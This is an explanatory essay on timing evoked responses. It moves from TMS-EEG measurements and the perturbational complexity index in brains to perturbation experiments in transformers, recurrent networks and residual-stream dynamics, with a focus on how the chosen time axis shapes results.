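# Defining the time course of an evoked response in a neural network

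## How a brain's response to a pulse is timed, and what a network offers instead

An evoked response is the change in a system's activity that follows a brief, deliberate disturbance. Neurologists evoke responses in the brain with flashes, clicks or magnetic pulses, record the electrical activity that follows, and plot it against time. This plot, called the time course, shows when each region reacted, how far the activity travelled and when it died away. The complexity of the response to a magnetic pulse helps to distinguish conscious people, including patients who can move only their eyes, from unconscious ones.

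Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, allow the same kind of experiment. An experimenter can change some of the numbers inside a network at one point in its computation, then follow the effects without intervening again. The change corresponds to the pulse, and the difference it makes to later states is the evoked response. But the experimenter has to choose a time axis, an ordering of the network's states to plot the response against. A brain's response unfolds in milliseconds. A network's response could be plotted against its layers, the words it produces, the repetitions of a loop or the cycles of the chip it runs on, and a pulse that looks brief on one of these axes can look endless on another. Brain researchers can take milliseconds for granted, but knowing what milliseconds do for their experiment helps in choosing an axis for a network.

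### One pulse through one cortex

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS, an operator holds a coil against the scalp and sends a current of about 5,000 amperes through it for a few hundred microseconds. The current creates a magnetic field of 1 to 3 tesla, which passes through the skull and induces an electric field in a small patch of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, causing neurons there to fire. Electroencephalography, or EEG, records voltages from the cortex through electrodes on the scalp, often 5,000 times a second. Each electrode is a channel, meaning one quantity recorded at each of those times. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the combined method in detail.

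The response to a single pulse is hard to see because the brain's ongoing fluctuations are large enough to hide it. The operator therefore repeats the pulse, typically more than a hundred times, aligns the recordings to the moment of the pulse, and averages them. Averaging cancels out fluctuations that have no fixed relation to the pulse and leaves activity that follows it at a fixed delay.

Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *COALIA*, trace one such averaged response through the cortex of an awake person. The coil was over the right motor cortex, and the strip of cortex under it, the right precentral gyrus, reacted within 15 milliseconds. Activity had reached the right precuneus, on the inner face of the hemisphere towards the back of the head, by 40 milliseconds, and it appeared in the left precuneus at about 60. The right frontal lobe followed at 110 to 120 milliseconds and the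 right superior parietal cortex at 175. The whole response lasted about 350 milliseconds.

These delays, or latencies, reflect the distance a signal travels through the cortex and what the regions along the way do with it before passing it on. Bensaid and colleagues compared the human recording with a simulated brain of 66 cortical regions and a thalamus (the relay station deep in the brain), in which the delay between two cortical regions is the distance between them divided by the speed of nerve signals. The simulated response spread through the same regions in the same order, though it reached the parietal cortex at 150 milliseconds and was over by 250. According to Ziemann and colleagues, distant regions also send activity back to the area the pulse first stimulated, and this returning activity probably accounts for much of the later response.

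Sleep changes the response within minutes, even though the brain's wiring stays the same. In deep sleep, the first deflection nearly doubles in size and arrives later. A single large negative wave follows, peaking at about 150 milliseconds, and the quick succession of later waves disappears.

Sensory responses to the pulse also contaminate the later part of the recording. The coil clicks as it fires, and its field stimulates nerves in the scalp. The brain responds to the sound and the sensation with a negative wave at about 100 to 120 milliseconds and a positive one at about 180 to 200. Averaging cannot remove these waves because they also follow the pulse at a fixed delay. Laboratories play masking noise through earphones and put foam under the coil, but Ziemann and colleagues know of no successful attempt to block this sensory input completely. A late wave is therefore weaker evidence of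 activity spreading through the cortex than an early one, unless the experimenters have dealt with the click.

### From a recording to a single number

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) reduced such recordings to a number called the perturbational complexity index (PCI). The index is based on the idea that a conscious brain should respond to a pulse in many regions, and that those regions should respond differently from one another.

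The procedure averages the response over repeated pulses, 150 in the paper's worked example, and uses the first 300 milliseconds. The team estimated the electric currents at many points on the cortex, known as sources, from the voltages at 60 electrodes. They then tested whether the current at each source and time sample was stronger than chance would produce. They recorded the results in a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each time sample, writing 1 if the current was stronger and 0 if it was not. Finally, they measured how far the matrix could be compressed and normalised the result.

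Activity from before the pulse determines what counts as "stronger than chance". *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?* (2024) describes one way to set the threshold, in which experimenters resample the pre-pulse recording many times and note the largest amplitude in each resample. A source counts as active only at moments when its amplitude exceeds the 99th percentile of those maxima.

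The compression step uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, a count of the distinct patterns needed to build a sequence. A program reads the sequence from left to right and ends a pattern as soon as the stretch it is reading has not occurred before. The sixteen digits 0101010101010101 break into three patterns: 0, 1, and one long stretch that repeats them. The sixteen digits 0001101001000101 break into six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. To apply the count to a matrix, one lays its entries end to end.

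The raw count grows with the size of the matrix and with the mixture of ones and zeros in it, so Casali's team divided it by the value that a random sequence of the same length and mixture would approach:

PCI = (c × log₂N) / (N × H)

H = −p × log₂p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of patterns, N is the number of entries in the matrix (sources multiplied by time samples), and p is the fraction of entries that are 1. The source entropy, H, has a maximum of 1 when ones and zeros are equally common (p = 0.5) and is about 0.47 at p = 0.1. Dividing by H keeps the index from rising merely because more of the cortex was active.

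The normalisation works only for long sequences. A very long random matrix scores close to 1. With sixteen entries, the irregular sequence above scores about 1.57, and the alternation of 0 and 1 scores 0.75, which is higher than any waking brain that Casali's team measured. With 100,000 entries, the same alternation scores only 0.0005. A network with few steps and few channels could therefore get a high PCI from a trivial pattern.

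The definition is still in use. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) gives the same formula in slightly different notation, and *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) still refers to the 2013 procedure. Researchers now typically stimulate several sites and keep the highest value, so the score describes the best response they found.

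### When the waking and the sleeping brain part ways

Casali's team measured values between 0.44 and 0.67 in 32 healthy people who were awake. The values fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 in the 24 of them who were also tested in dreamless sleep or under one of three anaesthetics. The site and strength of the pulse made no significant difference, provided the pulse was strong enough to produce a response. The gap between the two ranges can be narrower. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) reported waking values as low as 0.32.

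Casali's team also computed the index cumulatively to see how it built up after the pulse. The curves for conscious and unconscious brains rose together for about the first 100 milliseconds, then the conscious curve kept rising while the other levelled off. When the team divided the response into 25-millisecond bins, the growth rates differed most between 50 and 150 milliseconds. A recording that stopped at 50 milliseconds would have captured the strongest part of the response near the coil but missed most of the difference between the two conditions.

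The levelling-off is less sharp than the 100-millisecond mark suggests. Rosanova and colleagues compared healthy people with 16 brain-injured patients who opened their eyes but showed no sign of awareness. The index reached its maximum at 272 milliseconds on average in the healthy group and at 197 in the patients, so the patients' curves were still rising slowly well after 100 milliseconds. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the maximum is timed at the first moment the index, rounded to two decimals, reaches its peak, so even a small late increase counts. The researchers had also chosen these patients for their low PCI, so the low final values are not evidence by themselves. The timing is more informative. In the patients, high-frequency activity near the coil dropped sharply from about 103 milliseconds after the pulse, a sign that the neurons there had fallen silent. Complexity also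 stopped growing early where this silence was deepest early on.

A sleeping brain can score low on the index even when its response to a pulse is widespread and long. In one sleeper, a pulse with an induced field of 90 volts per metre set off a brief local reaction, and the index was 0.21. With 160 volts per metre, the reaction spread over much of the cortex and many regions stayed active for a few hundred milliseconds, but the index was only 0.23. The same person had scored 0.51 when awake, with the weaker pulse. (In these sleep experiments the stronger pulse went to a different site, but site had made no difference in waking subjects.) The index stayed low because the regions had all switched on and stayed on together, and a matrix like that compresses very well. The spread and duration of a response are therefore poor measures of how varied it is, which also matters in networks, where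 altering a single number can easily disturb everything computed after it.

### What comes free with a brain

Experimenters chose the 300-millisecond window, the statistical threshold and the sampling rate, which can affect a later version of the index that counts transitions between states. But they didn't have to define time itself, and this had four advantages.

All channels in a brain recording share a physical clock. When the right precuneus reacts at 40 milliseconds and the left at 60, the 20-millisecond difference is a fact about the brain, because a millisecond lasts as long in one region as in another. Rosanova and colleagues reduced their recordings to 725 samples a second and then kept half of those for the PCI, so each column of the matrix covered about 2.8 milliseconds. Halving the rate reduced the number of columns without changing the order of events or the intervals between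 them.

Each row of the matrix also follows one unit, a patch of cortex that exists before and after the pulse. It therefore makes sense to say that the patch responded, fell silent and responded again when activity returned to it. The silence that Rosanova and colleagues found in their patients is a finding only because the same tissue had been active a moment before.

The brain's ongoing activity is the reason pulses have to be repeated, but it also provides the baseline for distinguishing a response from a fluctuation. Modellers who compute PCI on simulated brains have to supply this activity themselves. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (2023) uses fresh random noise in each trial, shuffles the 300 milliseconds before the stimulus 500 times, and derives the threshold for a response from the result.

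Finally, the response ends. Phase-locking, the degree to which the brain's waves keep the same timing from one trial to the next, is better evidence of this than the PCI curve, whose peak at 272 milliseconds is close to the edge of the usual window. Rosanova and colleagues' recordings ran to 600 milliseconds after the pulse, but in healthy waking subjects the last significant phase-locking came at 248 milliseconds on average, compared with 168 in deep sleep. They left at least two seconds between pulses, ample time for the response to die away. Ziemann and colleagues describe longer-lasting changes in the strength of brain rhythms, up to 850 milliseconds after a pulse, but these vary in phase from trial to trial, so averaging across trials removes them.

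### The parts of a network, and what they lack

An artificial neural network processes lists of numbers in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list, combines its entries using weights fixed during training, applies a simple non-linear rule and outputs a new list. One run of an input through all the layers is a forward pass. In the simplest design, the feedforward network, each layer computes once per pass, and nothing happens between passes.

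Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of these models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Layers also contain attention, which brings information from earlier positions into the current one. To write text, the model makes a forward pass, selects a next token, appends it and makes another pass. At every layer, attention needs a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token. The program stores these vectors, called cached states, to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

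A recurrent network instead carries a state, a fixed-size list of numbers, and computes a new state at each step from the old one and the next piece of input. State-space models are recurrent networks with a learned, mostly linear update. Looped transformers send each token through the same block of layers several times before moving on.

The table compares these designs with the brain, taking for each the axis that its structure most readily suggests.

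| Network and axis | Shared physical clock | Units that exist throughout | Activity before the pulse | A response that ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network or transformer, layer by layer | No | No; a transformer's residual stream persists, but each layer acts on it once | Only the results of earlier layers | It stops when the layers run out |
| Transformer, token by token | No | In part; the same layers run again, but only cached states and the text carry over | Yes, if text precedes the pulse | Not necessarily |
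| Recurrent network or state-space model, step by step | No | Yes, the recurrent state | Yes, if the network has already run for some steps | Depends on the learned update |
| Looped transformer, iteration by iteration | No | Yes, while the loop works on one token | Yes, if the pulse comes after the first iteration | It may fade, or the loop may stop first |

Neural networks have no built-in clock. Where one result depends on another, the mathematics fixes the order of computation but not the time between steps. Layer 10 comes after layer 9, but the interval between them is undefined, and nothing makes it equal to the interval between layers 30 and 31. The chip running the network does have a clock, but the time a layer takes depends on the machine and its other workload, and the network would compute the same function on a slower machine.

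The end of a response also needs careful definition. If time is counted in layers, a response stops at the final layer however strong it still is, so a researcher who reported that it "died out at layer 40" of a 40-layer network would only be reporting the network's size. If time is counted in tokens, the response can instead persist, because a key or value that the pulse altered in the cache stays there for as long as the program keeps it, and later tokens can continue to draw on it. They may use it less over time, but the entry itself does not fade the way a voltage in the cortex does. In a recurrent network, a disturbance can decay because every step rewrites the state, but training may also have produced a state that preserves it.

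A brain's activity fluctuates before the pulse, and experimenters use those fluctuations to set the threshold for a response. A network lacks this background activity, and of the features it lacks, this is the one whose absence looks most like an advantage. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input with the same random choices, once with the pulse and once without, and subtract one run from the other, which is impossible with a brain. The difference is exact apart from small rounding effects, so there is no need to average over 150 trials. But without the fluctuations, there is no baseline from which to set a threshold. Almost every number computed downstream of the pulse differs between the two runs by some amount, perhaps in the sixth decimal place. If any difference counts as a response, the matrix fills with ones, its entropy is zero, and the formula for PCI divides by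 zero.

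## Mapping which states a pulse can reach before choosing a time axis

Some entries of that matrix can never become one. A pulse can alter a later state only if the network computes that state from the altered one, directly or through intermediate states. These reachable states are the pulse's reach, and an experimenter can list them without running the network. A protocol needs this list first because the list helps separate timing that comes from the network from timing that comes from the choice of axis.

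### An order with gaps in it

The list of reachable states comes from a dependency graph, a diagram with a point for every state and an arrow from state A to state B wherever the network uses A to compute B. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) draw a transformer's graph as a grid, with token positions along the bottom and layers up the side. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. The state at position 5 after one layer depends on the states at positions 1 to 5 after the layer below, so every arrow goes up one layer and either stays at the same position or moves to a later one.

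If a path of arrows leads from A to B, then A comes before B. Many pairs have no path in either direction. For example, the state after layer 4 at position 3 isn't used to compute the state after layer 1 at position 4, or vice versa. Mathematicians call an order that leaves some pairs unordered a partial order.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes the same gaps in networks of computers that exchange messages. One event happened before another if both took place on the same machine in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such links connects them. Two events with no chain between them are concurrent. A clock is any rule that gives each event a higher number than every event that happened before it. Many clocks fit this definition, and they can number concurrent events in different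 orders and all be correct, because the "happened before" relation is only a partial order.

A time axis for a network is a slightly looser version of this kind of clock. It may put several states in the same step, even if some depend on others, but it must not put a state at an earlier step than anything that went into computing it. If no path connects two states, their order on the axis is a convention. For example, a chip that handled one state at a time could compute a transformer's four states after layers 2 and 3 at positions 3 and 4 in five different orders.

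### Four blocks and six positions

*Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) describes a transformer as evolving along two ordered dimensions, sequence position and layer depth. Either can serve as the time axis, and a small example shows how much the choice matters.

For example, a transformer with 4 blocks (layers) processing a text of 6 tokens has 30 states, 5 at each position. These are the embedding (the vector that represents the token as it enters the network) and the residual stream after each of the 4 blocks. The pulse changes the state after block 1 at position 3. In the table, ● marks the states it can reach if the text stays the same, and ○ marks those it can reach only if the text changes.

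| State | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 4 | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| After block 3 | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| After block 2 | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| After block 1 | – | – | pulse | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Embedding | – | – | – | ○ | ○ | ○ |

With the text fixed, the pulse can reach 12 states: those after blocks 2 to 4 at positions 3 to 6. It cannot reach positions 1 and 2 because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. It also cannot reach the states after block 1 at positions 4 to 6, even though they belong to later tokens, because the network computes them from the embeddings, which the pulse does not change.

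If time is counted in layers, this response takes 3 steps, with 4 positions changed at each. It appears at all 4 positions in the first step and stays there through the last block. If time is counted in tokens, the same response takes 4 steps, with 3 layers changed at each, and it reaches one new position per step.

The 12 states form 66 pairs, and the wiring determines the order of only 30. Another 18 pairs consist of two positions in the same layer, which are simultaneous on the layer axis but successive on the token axis. The remaining 18 pairs each combine a deeper state at an earlier position with a shallower state at a later position, and the two axes give them opposite orders. For example, the statement that the pulse "got to the last block before it got to the next token" is true on the token axis but false on the layer axis.

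The count of 12 assumes that attention at each position covers all earlier positions and that no effect of the pulse disappears. In principle, two effects could cancel exactly, or rounding could erase a very small one. Twelve is therefore a maximum. At states the pulse cannot reach, the two runs should agree exactly, so a difference there points to a mistake in the code or to rounding that varies between runs.

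Many models restrict attention to a sliding window of recent positions, which changes which states a pulse can reach. Suppose each position in the example can draw only on itself and the position just before it. The pulse can then reach 2 positions after block 2, 3 after block 3 and 4 after block 4, or 9 states in all. Counted by token, these states are 3 changed layers at position 3, 3 at position 4, 2 at position 5 and 1 at position 6. The response seems to spread along the layer axis and fade along the token axis, but both patterns come entirely from the wiring. DeLise and Cromelin show that, in general, information can travel at most L × (W − 1) positions in a model with L layers and a window of W positions.

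*Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) gives a mechanical method for larger networks. It uses a square table with a row and a column for every position. An entry is 1 if a single layer lets information pass from the row's position to the column's, and 0 otherwise. The diagonal is all ones because the residual stream carries each position's state to the next layer. Multiplying the table by itself and replacing any number above 1 with 1 gives the reach after two layers, and each further multiplication adds a layer. In the example, the row for position 3 gives the reach after block 2 in the original table, after block 3 in its square and after block 4 in its cube. If the layers have different attention patterns, each needs its own table. For example, Muse Glimmer, one of the models that DeLise and Cromelin tested, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window followed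 by one with full attention.

The method also rules out some time axes. In a model such as BERT, where every position attends to every other, a change at position 6 can affect position 1 one layer later, so a time axis that follows token order would put some effects before their causes. Li and Guo group positions that can all influence one another into a single unordered class.

### Letting the text change

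The 12 states belong to a fixed-token run, in which the experimenter supplies the same text with and without the pulse. In a free-running run, the network continues from its own output, so the final state at one position influences which token enters at the next. This adds an arrow to the graph from the top of one column to the bottom of the next.

Suppose positions 1 to 3 hold the prompt and the network writes the tokens at positions 4 to 6. The pulse alters the last state at position 3, so the program picks a different token for position 4. That token has a different embedding, so all 5 states at position 4 can change. All 5 states at positions 5 and 6 can change too, because their tokens can now differ. These 15 states and the 3 at position 3 make 18. If the experimenter instead supplied the original tokens at positions 5 and 6, the embeddings there would stay the same and the total would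 be 16.

The added arrows also complete the order. The state after block 4 at position 3 now comes before the embedding at position 4, so the 18 states form a single sequence that runs up one column and then up the next. The layer axis still orders events within a single forward pass, but it fails across positions because it puts the embedding at position 4 at the start, ahead of the block-4 state that led to it.

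Lamport described a similar failure. Someone makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The computers may number the friend's request first, because the call is not among the messages they exchange. The chosen token in a language model is just as easy to overlook. It travels through the surrounding program, so a graph of the layers alone will leave it out.

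A pulse in a free-running run can leave the text unchanged. If the runs with and without the pulse use the same random choices and produce the same tokens, the response stays within the original 12 states. A near tie between two candidate tokens can determine whether the other 6 change, so a researcher should record whether and where the texts first differ.

### Recurrent networks and shortcuts

The states of a recurrent network with one layer form a single chain, so they have only one possible order. In a run of 6 steps, for example, a pulse at step 3 can reach the states at steps 4, 5 and 6, in that order.

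The gaps return when recurrent layers are stacked. Each layer then uses its own state from the previous step and the state of the layer below at the current step. With 4 layers, 6 steps and fixed inputs, a pulse to layer 1 at step 3 can reach 15 states: layers 2 to 4 at steps 3 to 6, just as in the transformer, and layer 1 at steps 4 to 6. The pulse can reach the 3 extra states in layer 1 because each layer connects to itself at the next step, a connection that a transformer block lacks.

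Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers, raise a different problem because they let a pulse reach the same state by routes of different lengths. Suppose the input feeds layer 1, layer 1 feeds layer 2, and layer 2 feeds the output, with a shortcut from layer 1 straight to the output. A pulse to layer 1 can then reach the output through either one connection or two, and the graph does not show when the effect arrives.

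Fischer, Köhler and Pfeil (2018) worked out the possible answers in *The streaming rollout of deep networks*. A rollout specifies, for each connection, whether the signal crosses it within the current time step or arrives at the next one. A sequential rollout keeps as many connections as possible within the step, while a streaming rollout makes every connection take one step. A connection from a layer to itself must always take a step, since the layer would otherwise need its own output to compute it. They proved that the number of valid rollouts grows exponentially with the complexity of the network. The small network above has four connections and no loops, so it has 2⁴ = 16 rollouts.

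Under the sequential rollout, the pulse to layer 1 changes the output once, in the same step. Under the streaming rollout, it changes the output one step after the pulse through the shortcut and two steps after the pulse through layer 2. The same connections can therefore produce an output response that lasts one step or two, depending on the rollout.

The gap widens in larger networks. Fischer and colleagues trained image classifiers on sequences of noisy pictures. In one network, whose shortest path from input to output had 4 connections and whose longest had 6, the first answer came 2 update steps earlier under streaming than under the sequential rollout. Across seven increasingly deep networks, the time to the first answer stayed constant under streaming but grew in proportion to depth under the sequential rollout.

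The choice of timing can change what a network computes. A plain feedforward network computes the same function under both rollouts. With skip connections and a changing input, however, the streaming output combines a recent signal from the shortcut with an older one from the long route. The network can then give different answers under the two rollouts, and weights trained for one may not suit the other, so the protocol should keep the timing that the network normally runs with. By contrast, an experimenter can read a transformer's fixed-token response by layer or by token without changing its values.

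Signals that arrive early have also been processed less. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose layers all run at the same time on successive observations. In an agent with N layers and no skip connections, each action is based on an observation that is N layer-times old. Skip connections let the agent act on newer observations, but those observations pass through fewer layers. In a network with skip connections, the first response to a pulse at the output may therefore be a rough version of an effect that appears in more refined form a few steps later.

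A transformer's residual stream is a skip connection around every block. Each skip spans only one block, so the change that goes through a block and the change that goes around it meet at that block's output, in the same step of the layer axis. Some recent models have longer shortcuts. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), layers receive a weighted mix of earlier outputs, stored in groups that each span four transformer blocks. If a pulse alters one of these stored outputs, the change can reach a layer dozens of places further up through a single connection, so the protocol has to specify whether arrival time is measured in connections crossed or layers passed.

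### The size of a response within its reach

A dependency graph contains no information about how strongly one state affects another. *LT2* (2026) estimates this for looped transformers with a sliding window. Each pass through the loop extends the reach by about another window, but the influence of an input at distance d has an upper bound:

influence ≤ C × (1 − α)^⌈d/w⌉

Here C is a constant, w is the window width, α is the share of each state that the residual stream carries over unchanged (typically between 0.9 and 0.99), and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. At α = 0.9, the bound falls to a hundredth of C when information needs two windows to arrive and to a thousandth when it needs three. Extra passes don't help, and MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* draws the same conclusion for ordinary stacked layers, whose effective range stays near one window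 no matter how deep the network is. However, the estimate in *LT2* assumes that attention spreads evenly over the window, while trained attention often concentrates on a few positions.

DeLise and Cromelin tested how much information gets through in practice by running five language models with cached states kept for only the latest 512 positions. They placed a secret code just far enough back that its own cached states were gone. Only the states of later tokens could still carry the code, and the connections in all five models allowed this. When choosing the code from four candidates, Qwen2.5 0.5B was correct in 32% of trials, little better than the 25% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B was correct in 82% and Muse Glimmer 30B in 100%. Either a faint trace is enough to identify a code, or trained attention passes on more information than evenly spread attention would. The code was barely more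 than one window back, so these results do not test the bound at long distances.

Distance from the pulse can also be a poor guide to the size of the response. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, gave language models a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Luick shrank the vector at one position by 5% as it entered the network, kept the text fixed, and measured the length of the difference vector at every later layer and position. The pulse can reach every later position from the first layer onwards, but at the end of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, the response had a sharp second peak 63 positions after the pulse. This is just before the altered token repeats, where the model has to predict it. In the early layers, the peak was at 64 positions, on the repeated token itself, and it moved mainly in the second half of the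 network.

Luick also varied the pulse's strength. As long as the pulse shrank the vector by less than 10%, the response kept its shape and grew in proportion to the pulse. With a fixed threshold for what counts as a response, a stronger pulse would therefore seem to spread to more positions, although only the scale of the pattern had changed.

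## Layer depth as time

An experimenter can plot a transformer's response against its layers using a single disturbed forward pass. The experimenter changes the residual stream after one layer at one token position, lets the remaining layers run, and saves the stream after each of them. Subtracting the states from an undisturbed pass on the same text gives a difference vector after each later layer, at the changed position and every position after it. This fixed-token run has one step for each remaining layer.

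The change can take several forms. Luick shortened one token's vector. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a vector for a concept such as "betrayal". Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, shifted one token's vector to a set of nearby points, and *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes moving the state somewhere else altogether. The choice of pulse matters because a layer reacts more strongly to some directions of change than to others.

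### Why a pulse stays in the residual stream

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the layer number as time and writes the transformer's update as

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at all positions after ℓ layers, and f_ℓ is what the next layer computes from it and adds. A pulse d_ℓ turns x_ℓ into x_ℓ + d_ℓ. Subtracting the undisturbed run from the disturbed one gives the rule for the response:

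d_{ℓ+1} = d_ℓ + [f_ℓ(x_ℓ + d_ℓ) − f_ℓ(x_ℓ)]

The term d_ℓ is the existing difference, which the stream copies forward unchanged, and the bracket is the layer's reaction to it. If no layer reacts, a difference of length 1 after layer 5 of a 40-layer network still has length 1 after layer 40, and the plot shows a response that never fades. The difference shrinks only if later layers write something that opposes it. If each layer cancelled a tenth of the difference it received, about an eighth would remain after 20 layers.

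Lasting activity in the cortex is a sign that neurons keep firing, often because regions send signals back and forth, which neuroscientists call reverberation. A difference in a residual stream can last without any such activity because the stream passively carries it forward. At the pulsed position, an experimenter can subtract the original pulse from the recorded difference to see what the layers have added since. At other positions there is no pulse to subtract, but the stream still carries forward any difference that attention has delivered there. The size of the change each layer adds is therefore better evidence of continuing activity than the size of the accumulated difference.

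Some pulses can also travel through the residual stream without at first changing what any layer computes. Each part of a layer normalises the stream before reading it, rescaling it to a standard length. Jaca and colleagues show that this removes any part of a small pulse that points along the existing state, while the residual stream still carries that part forward. A pulse that only shortens a vector, like Luick's, should therefore have almost no effect on the first attention step. It begins to have an effect once the layer adds its usual output to the shortened vector, because the sum then points in a slightly different direction.

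### Luick's 52 steps

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out the two stages of a layer separately. Attention reads the stream and adds its output to it. A feed-forward network then reads the sum, processes each position on its own, and adds its own output. Luick recorded the stream after each stage, which gave 52 steps for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, 56 for the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, and 96 for the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL. Unlike the extra samples in a faster EEG recording, these steps alternate between two operations, and only attention can bring the response to a new position.

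Between about step 30 and step 40, the second peak in Gemma's response, averaged over 32 of the repeated random sequences, moved from 64 positions after the pulse to 63. So the response first indicated that the same token had come up again, and later that the model was about to predict it.

The peak made the same shift in the other two models, but at different steps. In GPT-2-XL, it shifted smoothly between about steps 30 and 60. In Llama, it shifted several times in the early layers before settling at 63. The shift began at around step 30 in both Gemma and GPT-2-XL, but that step is 58% of the way through Gemma and only 31% of the way through GPT-2-XL, which is a deeper network. Their latencies are therefore similar when measured by step number but not by fraction of depth. Nothing in the networks determines which measure to use, so a protocol for comparing models has to specify one.

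Luick also measured how much each stage added to the response at 63 positions in Gemma. The response grew gradually, except for jumps at steps 13 and 45, which came from attention, and a sharp rise in the last two layers, which came mostly from the feed-forward stages. Over the whole pass, the attention and feed-forward stages contributed about equally.

For weak pulses, the length of the difference vector grew in proportion to the pulse's size at every step. Luick's other main measure, one minus the cosine of the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed streams, grew with the square of the pulse's size. Doubling the pulse doubles the first measure and quadruples the second, so a threshold chosen for one will not apply to the other. All these results come from random tokens in three fairly small models, and Luick did not test whether they hold for ordinary text.

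### Growing, recovering or turning

Jaca and colleagues followed small pulses through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In those middle layers, its size varied as the pulse size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which agrees with the proportional response that Luick found. For the smallest pulses, the response stopped shrinking because it had reached the limit of the model's 16-bit arithmetic. The same general pattern appeared in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct.

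They also measured what each part of a layer does to a small change. Attention and the feed-forward stage can both enlarge it, and normalisation counteracts the growth. They interpret the late shrinkage as the network committing to a next token. That may be right for their models, but the response Luick followed in Gemma rose sharply at the end, so responses don't always shrink in the late layers.

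Hahami and colleagues report something closer to recovery. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the part of the difference that lay along the injected vector decayed exponentially over later layers, and the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed streams shrank again. They conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance. However, each result has another possible explanation, so neither shows that the difference vector became shorter.

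The angle can shrink simply because the stream grows. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the residual stream's length grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, as expected when every layer adds to it. A difference of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 tilts the stream by 5.7 degrees. If the stream grows to length 100 and the difference does not change, the tilt falls to 0.6 degrees. The difference then has less effect on layers that normalise the stream before reading it, even though no layer has cancelled any of it.

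The part of the difference along the injected vector can decay because layers rotate the difference towards other directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examines each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the layer's effect on a very small change. In trained transformers, the earliest layers mainly rotated such changes, while the last layers had nearly symmetric Jacobians, which stretch or shrink changes along fixed directions. In untrained copies, the Jacobian of every layer after the first was nearly symmetric, so training produced much of the rotation. The difference could therefore lose most of its component along the injected vector within a few layers and still be large. Recording the difference's full length as well as its direction would distinguish rotation from cancellation.

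*Transformer Dynamics* provides better evidence of recovery. It describes experiments that displaced the residual stream to various points on a map of its main directions of variation. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to return towards its usual path. After displacements at layer 0, it often ended up far from that path, perhaps because a different starting point amounts to a different input word. Displacements at layer 31, the second to last, had an even more drastic effect, but the stream had almost no layers left in which to recover.

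*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small differences converge in shallow layers and diverge in deep ones, which contradicts the shape that Jaca and colleagues found. The conflict may come from the different measures the two works use rather than from the networks, but there is still no agreed curve that we should expect a new experiment to reproduce.

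Farid adds a reason not to predict the whole response from single layers. In Pythia, a family of open language models, training made each layer stretch small differences more, but it also reduced the alignment between the directions that consecutive layers stretch. If one layer doubles a difference along one direction and the next layer doubles differences along another, the original difference grows much less than fourfold. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors would therefore overestimate the response.

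### Ordered and chaotic networks

Theory from before the transformer shows what depth does to a difference without any training. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed very wide feedforward networks with random weights and no residual stream. They asked what happens to two nearby inputs as they pass through the layers. The answer depends on one number:

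χ₁ = σ_w² × average of [φ′(√q* × z)]²

The weights have variance σ_w² divided by the layer width. φ′ is the slope of each neuron's nonlinear activation function, q* is the mean squared input that neurons settle at after a few layers, and z is a standard normal random variable. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference by χ₁. Larger weights tend to increase χ₁, while neurons operating on the flat part of their activation function decrease it.

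When χ₁ is below 1, the network is ordered and the two inputs become steadily more alike. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is chaotic and the inputs move apart until their correlation levels off at a fixed value. Poole and colleagues call this chaos transient because it stops at the last layer, whereas chaos is usually defined by behavior over unlimited time.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the factor into a depth scale, the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs closes most of the distance to its final value. In the ordered regime the scale is

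ξ = −1 / ln χ₁

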